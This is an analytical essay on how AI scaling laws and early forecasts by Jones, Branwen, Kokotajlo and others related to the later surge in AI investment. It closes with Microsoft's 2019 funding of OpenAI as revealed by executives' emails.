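Scaling laws appealed to buyers of compute because they could predict a model's error before paying to train it. Hestness and colleagues had contrasted this predictability with the search for better network designs, which they said often depended on "unreliable epiphany". A lab could now spend a few thousand dollars training a series of small models and use the results to estimate the loss of a run costing millions. For one type of short, low-resolution video, Henighan and colleagues calculated that predicting the last frame almost as well as possible would take about 10,000 petaFLOPS-days and a model with around ten trillion parameters. At $450 per petaFLOPS-day,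 that computing would cost $4.5 million.

The same table can be read as a warning that returns diminish as spending grows. Going from 1 to 10 petaFLOPS-days costs about $4,000 more and lowers the loss by 0.29, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 costs about $4 million more and lowers it by only 0.20. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that diminishing returns follow from a power law.

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) used a power law relating computation to error to argue against continued scaling in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. They examined 1,058 research papers in five areas, collected the error rates of published models and the computation behind them, and fitted a line to the logarithms of both. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, the slope was −0.11, so the computation needed grew as roughly the ninth power of performance (95% interval: seventh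 to fourteenth). At that rate, halving the error takes about 500 (2^9) times as much computation. A second analysis, which estimated computation from the hardware used and the running time, gave an exponent of about 14 for ImageNet. The exponents in other areas ranged from 7.7 for question answering to around 50 for translation and object detection.

They then estimated the cost of reaching lower error rates. The best ImageNet models had an error rate of 11.5% and cost about $1 million to train. Under the more favorable of two formulas, reaching 5% would take 100,000 times as much computation and cost about $100 billion. The other formula, in which computation grows exponentially with performance, fitted the data about as well and gave a cost of $10^19, far more than the world economy produces in a year. For question answering, the more favorable formula gave a much lower cost, about $10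 million to go from an error rate of 4.6% to 2%.

Thompson and colleagues called the larger sums prohibitive and did not expect anyone to spend them. They used these figures to argue that progress would stagnate unless researchers found far more efficient methods.

Pesenti, the Facebook executive who predicted a limit on spending in 2019, did not doubt the returns. "We still see gains with increase of compute," he said that July, according to VentureBeat. Mic's *Artificial intelligence development is starting to slow down* reports that he told Wired in December that deep learning worked best when scaled up, but that scaling was becoming too expensive and the field was about to "hit the wall." Becker's Hospital Review quotes him from the same interview as saying, "The rate of progress is not sustainable."

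OpenAI was enthusiastic about a curve that, if anything, looked worse than the one Thompson and colleagues considered unaffordable. Under Kaplan's law, written in Thompson and colleagues' form, compute grows as the twentieth power of performance (1 ÷ 0.05 = 20), which is steeper than either of their estimates for ImageNet. The comparison is rough because loss and error rate are different measures.

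The two sides disagreed about the value of a lower error, which the graph does not show. At $450 per petaFLOPS-day, the tenfold step after the last row of the table would add about $40 million to the cost and lower the loss by 0.18, and the next would add about $400 million and lower it by 0.16. Whether such a step is worth taking depends on the buyer. A reduction of 0.16 may be worth very little to a laboratory that wants a better score on one test. But a company pays for training once and can then sell the model to any number of customers, so a small improvement can repay a large sum if enough of them want it.

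Thompson and colleagues also held more things constant in their projections than a real buyer would. They estimated the cost of reaching a set error rate on an existing test, whereas the later money went to systems that could do new things. They also assumed no progress in methods, although their own data suggested that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, the 100,000-fold gap would have closed in 15 years without extra spending. They had reasons for caution, since such progress might help ordinary models more than the best ones, or might itself depend on more computing. Still, the $100 billion they considered prohibitive is about a seventh of what Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to spend on capital projects in 2026.

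### From lower loss to useful ability

To forecast investment from a scaling law, one also has to estimate how a lower loss translates into useful ability and how that ability translates into revenue, because customers don't pay for a lower loss in itself.

Kaplan and colleagues did not settle whether a lower loss meant better performance on real language tasks, but wrote that this would be important to investigate. They also suspected that a smooth loss curve could hide abrupt changes, much as an observer can't tell from steady economic growth which inventions are behind it.

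GPT-3 supplied much of the missing evidence. Before then, adapting a language model to a new task usually took further training on thousands of labeled examples, sometimes hundreds of thousands. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on few-shot learning, in which the model gets an instruction and a few worked examples in its input but no further training. Average accuracy across 42 tests rose with model size, and it rose faster when the model got examples than when it got only an instruction.

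The clearest case is LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Other researchers had recently noted that doubling a model's size had gained only 1.5% on this test, and concluded that adding orders of magnitude of hardware and data was "not the path forward". GPT-3 scored 76% without examples in the prompt and 86% with them, compared with the previous record of 68%. The examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points but raised GPT-3's by 10. No one could have predicted that reversal from the loss curve, which was smooth across all the models.

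There are reasons to discount these results a little. GPT-3's training data contained a significant minority of the LAMBADA passages, though Brown and colleagues estimated that this had a negligible effect. The model also did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, it scored 30%, below the 37% of a much smaller model with specialized training. The evidence showed that ability generally rose with scale, but it couldn't be used to predict which abilities would appear or when.

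Henighan and colleagues took models trained to generate small images and retrained them to classify pictures. As the models grew, their loss at generating images flattened out near its floor, but their classification error kept falling along a straight line. A flattening loss curve therefore didn't prove that larger models had stopped becoming more useful. On mathematics problems harder than any in the training data, however, a large model did no better than a small one with the same training loss, so size helped only by lowering that loss.

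Outsiders noticed GPT-3's results quickly. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the report of a workshop, records that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from scaling up the model and its data, and that several expected much larger models to continue the trend. One compared the work to experiments at large particle accelerators, because it needed big teams with many kinds of expertise. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a widely read yearly survey of the field, also described the behavior that came with GPT-3's size as surprising. The scaling hypothesis went further than any of these measurements. It claims that making existing kinds of network much larger is enough to produce far more general abilities.

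### From useful ability to revenue

None of the scaling experiments measured how much anyone would pay for more accurate models. Hestness and colleagues opened their 2017 paper by assuming a feedback loop in which greater accuracy improves products, more people adopt them, and companies invest more in deep learning. This is a fair outline of what happened after ChatGPT, but they offered it as background and did not estimate its strength.

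Few-shot learning made the loop more plausible because it lowered the cost of applying a model to a new task. If every task needs its own labeled data and training, language models will be used only where the task justifies that expense. A model that takes instructions in ordinary language can serve thousands of small tasks, including ones its developer never thought of. Brown and colleagues cited the need for labeled data as a practical reason to want such a model. They presented no sales figures, and the first real evidence on revenue came from GPT-3's paying customers.

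*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (February 2022) reports that many institutions had begun building large models because scaling laws made the results predictable and because the models could go into systems that earned money, such as search engines. So nine months before ChatGPT was released, readers could have inferred from scaling laws that spending would rise.

GPT-3's fit to the scaling trend was real evidence that a surge in investment was coming, since a large shortfall would have made one much less likely. But the trend could also have held without anyone paying for the next step, which is roughly what Thompson and colleagues expected, so the likelihood ratio was above 1 but not very large. Few-shot learning was the stronger signal because it bore directly on how many people might find a use for one model. Neither gave any basis for predicting when a surge would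 come or that spending would reach a figure like $700 billion a year.

### The predicted breakdown and the Chinchilla correction

Kaplan and colleagues did not claim that their trend would hold indefinitely. Their formulas contradicted one another at large scale. They estimated that the amount of text needed for efficient training grew only as compute^0.27. But the amount of data also sets a lower limit on the loss, and that limit falls only as data^(−0.095). Combining the two gives a limit that falls as roughly compute^(−0.03), more slowly than the compute^(−0.05) of the main law. The two lines must therefore cross, and beyond that point the main law predicts a lower loss than the data allows.

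"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimated that its compute and data trends would cross at about 10,000 petaFLOPS-days, give or take a factor of ten, and that the laws would fail at or before that point. It also conjectured that models might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text. GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, more than a third of the central estimate. At $450 per petaFLOPS-day, even the top of the range would cost only about $45 million. The paper therefore gave readers in 2020 no grounds for extrapolating its trends to training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

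Henighan and colleagues met the same contradiction in image models and suggested that the best balance between model size and data might eventually change. In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised that balance in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models and found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Under Kaplan's rule, with a hundred times as much compute, the model would be about 29 times larger and use 3.5 times as much text. The new rule multiplies each by ten. To test it, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text as Gopher and clearly outperformed both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tasks.

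The correction strengthened the case for spending. Developers had been training models that were too large on too little text, so the compute they were buying could achieve more than the 2020 rule suggested. Chinchilla was also cheaper to run, because each prediction used a quarter as many parameters as Gopher's, which matters to a company with many customers. And if data grows as compute^0.5, the bound it sets falls as compute^(−0.0475) in Kaplan's formulas, nearly parallel to the main law, so the predicted breakdown almost disappears. However, training this way required much more text.

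The new numbers were also inexact. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) tried to replicate the work from partly reconstructed data and disputed the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues reported for one of their three methods.

Since 2024, a growing part of progress has come from training that the formulas of 2020 and 2022 do not describe. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. This speedup roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on scored tasks. The formulas relate training compute to how well a model predicts the next token, so they give no direct estimate of the return on reasoning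 models or reinforcement learning.

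## The people who argued for scale, and how their predictions fared

The scaling laws did not show whether anyone would pay for much larger training runs. Before 2022, a few people argued in public that such runs were coming or would be worthwhile. Not all of them foresaw the surge in AI investment. Some made claims only about compute or what larger models could do, and one of the most enthusiastic doubted that companies would pay.

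### Claims about compute and capability

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, testified before two House subcommittees on 26 June 2018. According to the transcript, House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he said OpenAI expected its compute trend, a doubling every three and a half months, to continue "for the next five years" on proven hardware. He illustrated the trend with a phone battery that lasts a day. If battery life had grown as fast as compute since 2012, the battery would last 800 years, and after five more years it would last 100 million years. The second increase is a factor of 125,000, close to the 145,000 that five years of such doublings produce.

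Five years later, the largest known training run, GPT-4's, used about 130 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, so growth fell short of Brockman's forecast by a factor of nearly a thousand. He was more careful in his written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*. There he also expected the trend to continue, but committed only to "substantial increases in compute each year" for at least five years, which fairly describes the period as a whole. He did not estimate the cost of this growth in either version.

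Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published *The Bitter Lesson*, a short and much-quoted essay, on 13 March 2019. He argued that methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge (Sutton, 2019). Researchers who build in what they know about a problem do better at first, he wrote, but then stop improving, and general methods based on search and learning overtake them as computation gets cheaper. Sutton traced this pattern through chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a speech-recognition contest of the 1970s, for example, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

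Sutton's argument depends on the falling price of computation. He did not mention larger budgets, and the argument would hold even if laboratories never increased their spending. A reader in 2019 could have accepted it and still expected compute to grow no faster than Moore's Law.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made the much stronger claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that models with trillions of parameters were both possible and worth building. He reached this conclusion because he had expected the benefits of scale to start fading by about 100 billion parameters, and GPT-3, which was well past that size, showed no sign of it. The essay is dated 28 May 2020, the day OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, though Branwen kept extending it for months.

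Branwen also answered the worry about diminishing returns. A model in training first learns which letters are common, then words, then grammar, and only later facts and logic. Each stage lowers the average error by less than the one before, but the later stages matter more to a reader. For example, anyone would notice the wrong pronoun if Janelle ate ice cream "because he likes sweet things", yet a model that always gets such pronouns right beats one that guesses by less than 0.02 bits per character. By Branwen's rough figures, humans score about 0.7 on the same scale. Small reductions in error could therefore bring large gains in ability, which made bigger models look like a better investment than the loss curve alone suggested. But Branwen said that he knew of nobody who could predict what larger models would learn.

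In 2020 he was one of the most enthusiastic believers in scale, but he did not forecast a surge in spending. He thought models with trillions of parameters would need a budget of perhaps $10 million to $100 million, which was trivial next to the cost of a particle accelerator. Even so, he thought it unlikely that many organizations would change their approach, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". He conceded in a note added to the essay in October 2025 that one roughly did follow.

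### Jones's billion-dollar run

Andy Jones's post *Are we in an AI overhang?*, published on the forum LessWrong in July 2020, is the most explicit early argument that large sums were about to flow into AI training. Jones thought GPT-3 had exposed a very large gap, or overhang, between what developers could already build and what anyone had tried. He expected GPT-3 to trigger projects a hundred times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, on timelines "measured in months".

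Jones began by comparing GPT-3's cost with the budgets of large technology companies. GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in computing and perhaps another $10 million in labor. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital goods, for a total of $120 billion, which Jones rounded down to $100 billion. A $1 billion training run would take 1% of the rounded figure. Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google, was raising $2 billion at a time for self-driving cars, a technology Jones thought was much further from market.

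Next he estimated how much computing the money would buy. He priced Nvidia's V100 chip at $10,000, assumed that it performed 30 trillion operations a second, and wrote off its cost over a year, which gives about $1,000 per petaFLOPS-day. A $1,000 gaming card with a faster mode for neural networks would bring that down to $25, though Jones doubted that anyone could reach that price in practice. At the higher price, $1 billion buys a million petaFLOPS-days, or about 275 times what GPT-3 used, compared with about 11,000 times GPT-3's use at the lower price.

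In 2018, Carey had calculated when the compute trend would exhaust much the same research budgets. Jones asked how much further the cost of a training run could rise. With GPT-3's $5 million as the current cost and Carey's $20 billion as the ceiling, there was room for 3.6 more tenfold increases, slightly more than Carey had found two years earlier. The largest runs had not become more expensive in the meantime.

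Jones then went through the things other than money that might stop a much larger run.

| Constraint | Jones's estimate | Jones's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws fail | Expected at about 10,000 petaFLOPS-days, far below what the budgets allow | Unclear; training on longer passages might postpone it |
| Length of input | 2,048 tokens, with costs rising as the square of the length | Fixable, but perhaps not within months |
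| Training text | 10 trillion tokens for a run 1,000 times GPT-3's size | Unlikely to bind, since the world's 130 million books hold more |
| Networking | 500,000 chips working together instead of 500 | Possibly serious; testing a solution could take more than months |
| Chip supply | GPT-3's chips equal about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-center sales | Several hundredfold projects could use up the supply, which is hard to expand within months |
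| Competition | Nothing like a patent protects a trained model, so rivals could drive profits toward zero | Minor while so much human work remains to be replaced |
| Cost of use | About $2 per page of output for a model 1,000 times larger | Still cheap |

The entry on chips undermines the post's timetable. If GPT-3's hardware was 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data center sales, one project a hundred times larger would use a whole quarter's sales, and three would use nine months' worth. Jones said that input length, networking and chip supply might each take longer than months to resolve. A reader in July 2020 could have accepted the argument about affordability and rejected "months" using only the information in the post.

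Commenters raised a different problem. One could not see what Google would do with GPT-3, and pointed out that anyone with the authority to spend $15 million would first have to believe in a large market. Another asked whether there was at least a 30% chance that Google was right to hold back. Someone replied that, even granting the 30%, it would be foolish not to bet $1 billion on the other 70%, since the prize was a trillion-dollar technology. On those figures the expected payoff is $700 billion, and the bet would break even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. But the calculation works only for an executive who already believes in the trillion-dollar prize and expects to keep most of it after competitors build the same thing.

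### Jones's own verdict, and what followed

Nine months later, a reader remarked that no public project had come close to a hundred times GPT-3's compute. Jones agreed, calling his post "pretty 'shrill'" and writing that reality had "substantially undershot my fears". GPT-3 had changed his own expectations enormously, and he had assumed others would react the same way, but he knew of nobody else who had dropped everything after GPT-3 to work on AI safety. He still believed that companies could afford vastly larger projects, but persuading the people who controlled the budgets was "apparently much harder than I thought". He now saw a substantial chance that someone would reveal a run ten times GPT-3's size within 18 months, but thought a run a hundred times its size was very unlikely in that time.

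The revised forecast did well. In April 2022, about a year after he made it, Google published PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens. By the usual formula, its training took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, or eight times GPT-3's total. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August with about 64 times GPT-3's compute, and released it in March 2023. Grok 4 reached about 1,600 times GPT-3's compute in July 2025.

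Jones was right about the direction and close on the cost of a single run. The hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, near his $1 billion, although under his method of writing chips off within a year, a three-month run would account for only about $200 million of that. His figure of $1 billion for a thousandfold run was about twice the estimated cost of Grok 4, which benefited from five more years of progress in chips.

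He was less sure about AI investment as a whole. He thought the largest models could in theory absorb up to $1 trillion if a model a thousand times larger proved clearly better than humans at a wide range of work, but he doubted that existing markets could supply that much. Four companies now plan to spend more than $720 billion in 2026 alone. That money pays for many data centers rather than one model, but ordinary corporate investment proved capable of far more than he expected.

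He was clearly wrong about the timing. The first run of roughly the size he described was finished 25 months after his prediction and became public after 32 months. It also came from OpenAI, whose budget was far smaller than the $20 billion budgets on which he based his case. Even his retraction shows how little an outsider could see, because OpenAI was then about 16 months from completing GPT-4.

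### Why Google and DeepMind had not acted

Branwen tried to explain why, if the money was available in 2020, nobody was spending it. He did so in a comment under Jones's post and again in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Google had invented the Transformer, and both its AI laboratories had enough chips, staff and money, but he thought they lacked "the courage of their convictions".

He thought Google Brain, the company's in-house laboratory, was too practical to pay for speculative projects and would build a very large model mainly when it could use it in a product such as Google Translate. DeepMind believed that general intelligence required recreating the abilities of a mammalian brain "module by module". It would spend heavily to scale up a method that already worked, as it had with its game-playing programs, but it expected to need to invent each module first. OpenAI had fewer people and no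 wealthy parent company, so it could not win by DeepMind's method and had little to lose by betting that simple networks would keep improving with size. Each success could also attract money for the next attempt.

Branwen inferred all this from public behavior. In October 2020, 152 days after GPT-3, he noted that nobody else had published a conventional model of even 17 billion parameters, a tenth of GPT-3's size. This was weak evidence, because a laboratory can train a model long before publishing it. In 2022, Branwen told a reader who asked for an update that both laboratories had "moved enormously towards scaling since May 2020". DeepMind had changed course fairly quickly, judging by when it apparently started work on its large model Gopher, so part of what he had described as inactivity was probably unpublished work.

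His main point still holds. Both laboratories had belonged to the same rich company throughout, so the change is explained by a run of successful results, not a sudden supply of money. But researchers' change of mind did not bring budgets as large as Jones had imagined, and even PaLM was only an eightfold increase. Branwen now thought the main obstacle was management, since Google Brain and DeepMind seemed unable to turn their research into products and kept losing people to startups. He thought Facebook's AI laboratory was moving toward scale only reluctantly.

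In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, from May 2022, he predicted that within two years companies would treat $10 million training runs as an increasingly ordinary expense. He expected the big companies to be "too terrified of PR" to let the public use their models directly, so startups would produce the striking applications. He also warned that venture capital was drying up, perhaps for a while.

ChatGPT appeared six months later. Branwen has since marked the forecast about the big companies as his most important wrong prediction. He compares ChatGPT to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 alarmed the United States into a space race, and argues that nobody can predict such events. He writes that nobody inside or outside OpenAI realized how popular a somewhat improved model with a more convenient web page would become. He has an obvious reason to call his largest error unpredictable,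 but he had followed the field closely for years, believed in scale more than almost anyone, and was still wrong about corporate behavior in both 2020 and 2022. Knowing that larger models would work evidently did not help much in predicting when companies would pay for them.

### Kokotajlo's history of the future

On 6 August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published *What 2026 looks like*, a scenario that covered both AI capability and money. He wrote an imagined history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had come true, and continued year by year to 2026. This method forces a writer to commit to details, but an error in one year carries over into the next.

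In the scenario, companies sell chatbots in 2022 that people pay for mainly because they are fun. By 2023 the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, take a year to train and use a significant fraction of Nvidia's output, and their revenue repays the training cost within about a year. Venture capital pours into startups whose products mostly don't work yet. In 2024 the excitement fades and nobody trains anything much larger, so the largest training run remains at about 5 × 10^25 operations. In 2025 developers lose interest in size and focus on letting models run longer before they answer. In 2026 AI assistants become useful for serious work, the stock market goes "crazy" about AI companies, capital is "pouring in" again, and there are not enough chips.

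*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of the scenario's predictions for 2022 to 2024. By its yearly counts, 19 were right, 9 were partly right or ambiguous, and 7 were wrong. The share that were right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of sixteen for 2024. These figures are only a rough guide, because the grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. The scenario's reputation is better than these results support. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo "got it all right", though it then lists several things he got wrong.

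Kokotajlo's forecasts were less accurate about money than about technology. He expected the largest models of 2023 to take a year and hundreds of millions of dollars to train. GPT-4 took about three months and cost about $40 million, so his cost estimate was too high unless one counts the full price of the hardware. The pause he predicted for 2024 did not happen. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta raised their combined capital spending to about $250 billion that year, about two thirds more than in 2022. Grok 4 used ten times the compute at which he had expected the largest training runs to level off.

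Model size may have plateaued later and at a higher level than predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo now leads, estimates with great uncertainty that no leading company has trained a model substantially larger than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The prediction that models would run longer before answering was correct, and reasoning models arrived roughly on schedule.

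He predicted the right direction for 2026 but gave no amount. He did write that the most a developer would pay for one training run would be a bit lower than the researcher Ajeya Cotra had assumed. After ChatGPT appeared, he admitted that a month earlier he had felt "mildly bad" about having put chatbots at the center of the story.

### Were they only lucky?

Few people would now look up a forum post from July 2020 if the surge had not come. Enough people make confident forecasts every year that a few must come true, so anyone who searches for correct predictions will find some. A fair test has to include the confident forecasts that failed.

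Some skeptics knew the same evidence as the people who argued for scale. The LessWrong post *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* accepted that people would make "wonderful new things" with larger models but predicted that the models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. This prediction was as definite as anything Branwen wrote, but in the opposite direction.

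Self-driving cars offer the closest parallel among technologies. In April 2019 Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none at the end of that year. In his written testimony to Congress, Brockman gave self-driving cars as an example of a transformative application "on the horizon" that could help add trillions of dollars to US output. His forecast about compute in the same testimony was sound, but the one about cars was early. Kokotajlo and Branwen were not optimistic about every new technology. Kokotajlo's scenario had self-driving cars still far off in 2023, and Branwen predicted in May 2022 that they would make no major progress in two years. Both were too pessimistic about Waymo, which was carrying paying passengers without drivers by 2023.

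An outsider in 2020 had several ways to distinguish the case for scaling language models from the case for self-driving cars. The most useful was to compare the consequences of a mistake. As one of Jones's commenters pointed out, driving leaves very little room for error, while a person can easily fix a bad paragraph. A language model that is right most of the time can therefore earn money and improve in use, whereas a car has to be almost perfectly reliable before it can carry passengers without a driver. The case for scale also rested on a published curve that had held over a hundredfold extrapolation. Self-driving companies had published nothing comparable that linked spending on computing to crashes. A car also has to carry its own computer, which limits the size of the model, while a chatbot can run in a data center.

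The forecaster's interests were a less reliable guide. Musk was selling cars and Brockman's organization needed large sums for computing, whereas Jones and Branwen had no product to promote. A reader who ignored everyone with something to sell would not have been misled by Musk's robotaxi prediction, but would also have missed Brockman's written forecast about compute, which held up reasonably well.

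These tests would have rated language models as more likely to work than self-driving cars. They were much less useful for predicting investment, because investors do not wait for a technology to work. Waymo could raise $2 billion in a single round while its market was still years away, but in the same year nobody would put $1 billion into a larger GPT-3. To foresee the surge, a forecaster also needed to know what would persuade the people who controlled the largest budgets. Jones concluded in 2021 that he had misjudged this, and Branwen made the same mistake a year later.

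## Microsoft's investment in OpenAI: what was public and what was not

In July 2020, Jones argued that a large technology company could afford a $1 billion training run. Microsoft had promised OpenAI $1 billion a year earlier, though that money was to cover several years of work. Microsoft's investment is the best-documented case of a company with a huge budget deciding to fund AI at scale, because two lawsuits have made Microsoft executives' emails public. Before 2022, forecasters had only press releases, interviews and a few contract terms.

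### What outsiders could see

On 11 March 2019, OpenAI, until then a nonprofit, announced a new company called OpenAI LP that could take money from investors, mainly to cover the cost of computing. OpenAI said it would "need to invest billions of dollars in upcoming years" in cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers. The new company had about 100 employees and was not working on commercial products. Investors in the first round could earn up to 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit would keep any profit beyond that.

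Asking for billions was weak evidence of a surge on its own, since an organization that needs billions will ask for them whether or not anyone is about to provide the money. Microsoft's agreement to invest was stronger evidence. Microsoft (2019) announced on 22 July that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI and help build a computing platform "of unprecedented scale" in Azure, its cloud computing service. OpenAI would move its work to Azure, and Microsoft would become its preferred partner for selling the results. OpenAI said it preferred to license some of its technology because building a product would have changed its focus.

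The companies did not release the terms of the agreement. They called it "multi-year" but did not say how many years, as the technology news site GeekWire pointed out. Some people guessed that much of the $1 billion was free Azure time. Brockman replied that it was a cash investment, according to SiliconANGLE (2019). That October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a conference that the company would probably need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised". In *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, Vanian (2019) compared this with the charity United Way, which says it raises $4.6 billion a year.

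In May 2020, Microsoft announced that it had built a supercomputer for OpenAI with 10,000 GPUs. Jones assumed that Nvidia's V100, the chip OpenAI used for GPT-3, cost $10,000 and performed 30 trillion operations a second. By those figures, the supercomputer's GPUs would have cost about $100 million and could have repeated GPT-3's training in 12 days, or completed a run seven times as large in three months. A reader of the announcement could therefore work out that the hardware for a much larger run already existed. In September 2020, Microsoft announced that it had exclusively licensed GPT-3.

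### What $1 billion implied

Readers could not tell from public reports how fast OpenAI would spend the money. Brockman said that OpenAI would call for the cash as needed and planned to spend it "in less than five years, and possibly much sooner", according to Silicon Republic's *Microsoft invests $1bn in OpenAI to develop Azure technologies* (2019). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Microsoft might not invest it all at once and could spread it over a decade or more, according to a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times as *How $1bn from Microsoft could help to mimic the brain*. Nadella's statement is the reporter's paraphrase, so it deserves less weight than Brockman's own words. The two statements are compatible if the billion was a maximum that OpenAI could draw on at its own pace.

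Microsoft's $1 billion, spread evenly, comes to $200 million a year over five years or $100 million a year over ten. GPT-3, which OpenAI published ten months after the deal, cost about $5 million in computing. The investment could pay for 20 to 40 training runs like GPT-3's each year, or one that cost 20 to 40 times as much.

No laboratory spends its whole budget on one final training run. Denain and Wu later estimated that final runs accounted for between about 10% (OpenAI in 2024) and 23% (MiniMax) of research computing. If OpenAI had spent all of Microsoft's money on computing in those proportions, it could have afforded a final run of $10 million to $46 million in a typical year. Cottier and colleagues' preferred estimate for GPT-4 is $40 million. The close match is partly luck, because nobody had published those proportions in 2020 and the estimates do not all count costs in the same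 way. Still, dividing one public number by another gave a reasonable estimate of the cost of the next frontier training run.

The same division casts doubt on Pesenti's December 2019 forecast that the cost of an experiment could not reach nine figures. Five months earlier, OpenAI, which was much smaller than Facebook, had secured enough money for a $100 million experiment, and on Brockman's timetable half a year's share would cover it. Pesenti's claim that such a cost was "not possible" was therefore already hard to defend, though he could have argued that OpenAI would be foolish to spend the money that way.

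Brockman also hinted at much larger sums. He told the Financial Times that OpenAI was testing whether a neural network close to the size of the human brain could become generally intelligent, and that such a network was about "five orders of magnitude" away. The article, which The Irish Times reprinted as *Microsoft invests $1bn in effort to replicate human brain*, took this to mean a computer 100,000 times more powerful. If a run that cost $1 million in 2019 grew 100,000-fold at constant prices, it would cost $100 billion. If computing became ten times cheaper every four years, the faster of Carey's two rates, the same run would still cost more than $5 billion after five years. Microsoft's billion could not pay for the experiment Brockman described, so anyone who took him seriously should have expected OpenAI to seek more money.

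The deal was a small commitment for Microsoft. Jones put the company's research and development budget at about $20 billion a year, so the deal would take between 0.5% and 1% of it. In the joint interview with Altman, Nadella compared the pursuit of human-level AI to Microsoft's work on quantum computers, another distant research goal. A company can afford several such projects without expecting any particular one to succeed. So although the deal was good evidence of what the next few training runs would cost, it did little to show that anyone would soon spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

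### Scaling, cloud sales or fear of rivals

In 2019, people offered several explanations for Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, and how much more it would invest depended on which was right. OpenAI's explanation was that neural networks would keep improving as they grew larger. If Microsoft believed this too, the first billion was a trial, and good results would lead to larger investments.

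Another possibility was that Microsoft invested to gain a cloud customer. Kahn (2019) observed that week, in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, that some of the cash might return to Microsoft as cloud purchases, and Altman said that most of the money would go on computing. Suppose that OpenAI spent $800 million of the $1 billion on Azure, and that each dollar's worth of computing cost Microsoft 50 cents to supply (both figures are invented). Microsoft's net cost would then be $600 million: $200 million that OpenAI spent elsewhere and $400 million for running the machines. The deal also gave Azure a well-known user. On this view, the deal was weak evidence about the future of AI, because cloud companies court prominent customers every year. It still added to AI investment, since Microsoft had to buy the chips wherever the money ended up.

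Microsoft might also have invested to protect itself from rivals. The Financial Times called Google "the acknowledged leader in advanced AI" among the big technology companies and noted that Google had bought DeepMind in 2014. Microsoft was also competing with Google and Amazon to sell cloud computing. If rivalry was the motive, future spending would depend heavily on what those companies did next.

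Some observers were unconvinced. Ben Recht, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, told Kahn that Microsoft already had one of the world's most respected private research institutions, and called OpenAI a "weird Silicon Valley vanity project".

### What the executives wrote to each other

The emails that help to settle the question came out between 2024 and 2026. The first became public through the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google (Confino, 2024, *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*). Many more came out through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a business. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and donated about $38 million to it. A jury found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge dismissed his claims on 18 May 2026 (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). GeekWire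 reviewed more than 200 of the documents and warns that they are a partial record selected to support Musk's case.

Under a 2016 agreement, OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 million for $60 million worth of Azure computing, which it quickly used up training a program to play the video game Dota 2. In August 2017, Altman asked Nadella for far more, "probably something like $300MM at Azure list prices", as quoted in Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026). Microsoft estimated that a deal of that size would need to bring in at least $500 million in extra revenue, according to an email quoted by Windows Central. Jason Zander, a senior cloud executive, told Nadella that the cost made it a "non-starter". Microsoft refused, and OpenAI took the project to Google's cloud.

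The discussion continued into January 2018, and few of the executives were impressed by OpenAI. Harry Shum, the head of AI research, had visited a year earlier and seen no sign of an immediate breakthrough. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Nadella could not tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft, though he thought OpenAI was pushing AI harder than any of Microsoft's own teams or customers. But the executives worried that OpenAI might leave for Amazon. Zander's worst case was that it would leave, criticize Azure in public and then share "some big new innovation" with a competitor.

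A forecaster who had read these emails in early 2018 would have had good reason to lower the odds of a surge, because Microsoft had considered a request for a few hundred million dollars of AI computing and concluded that it could not earn the money back.

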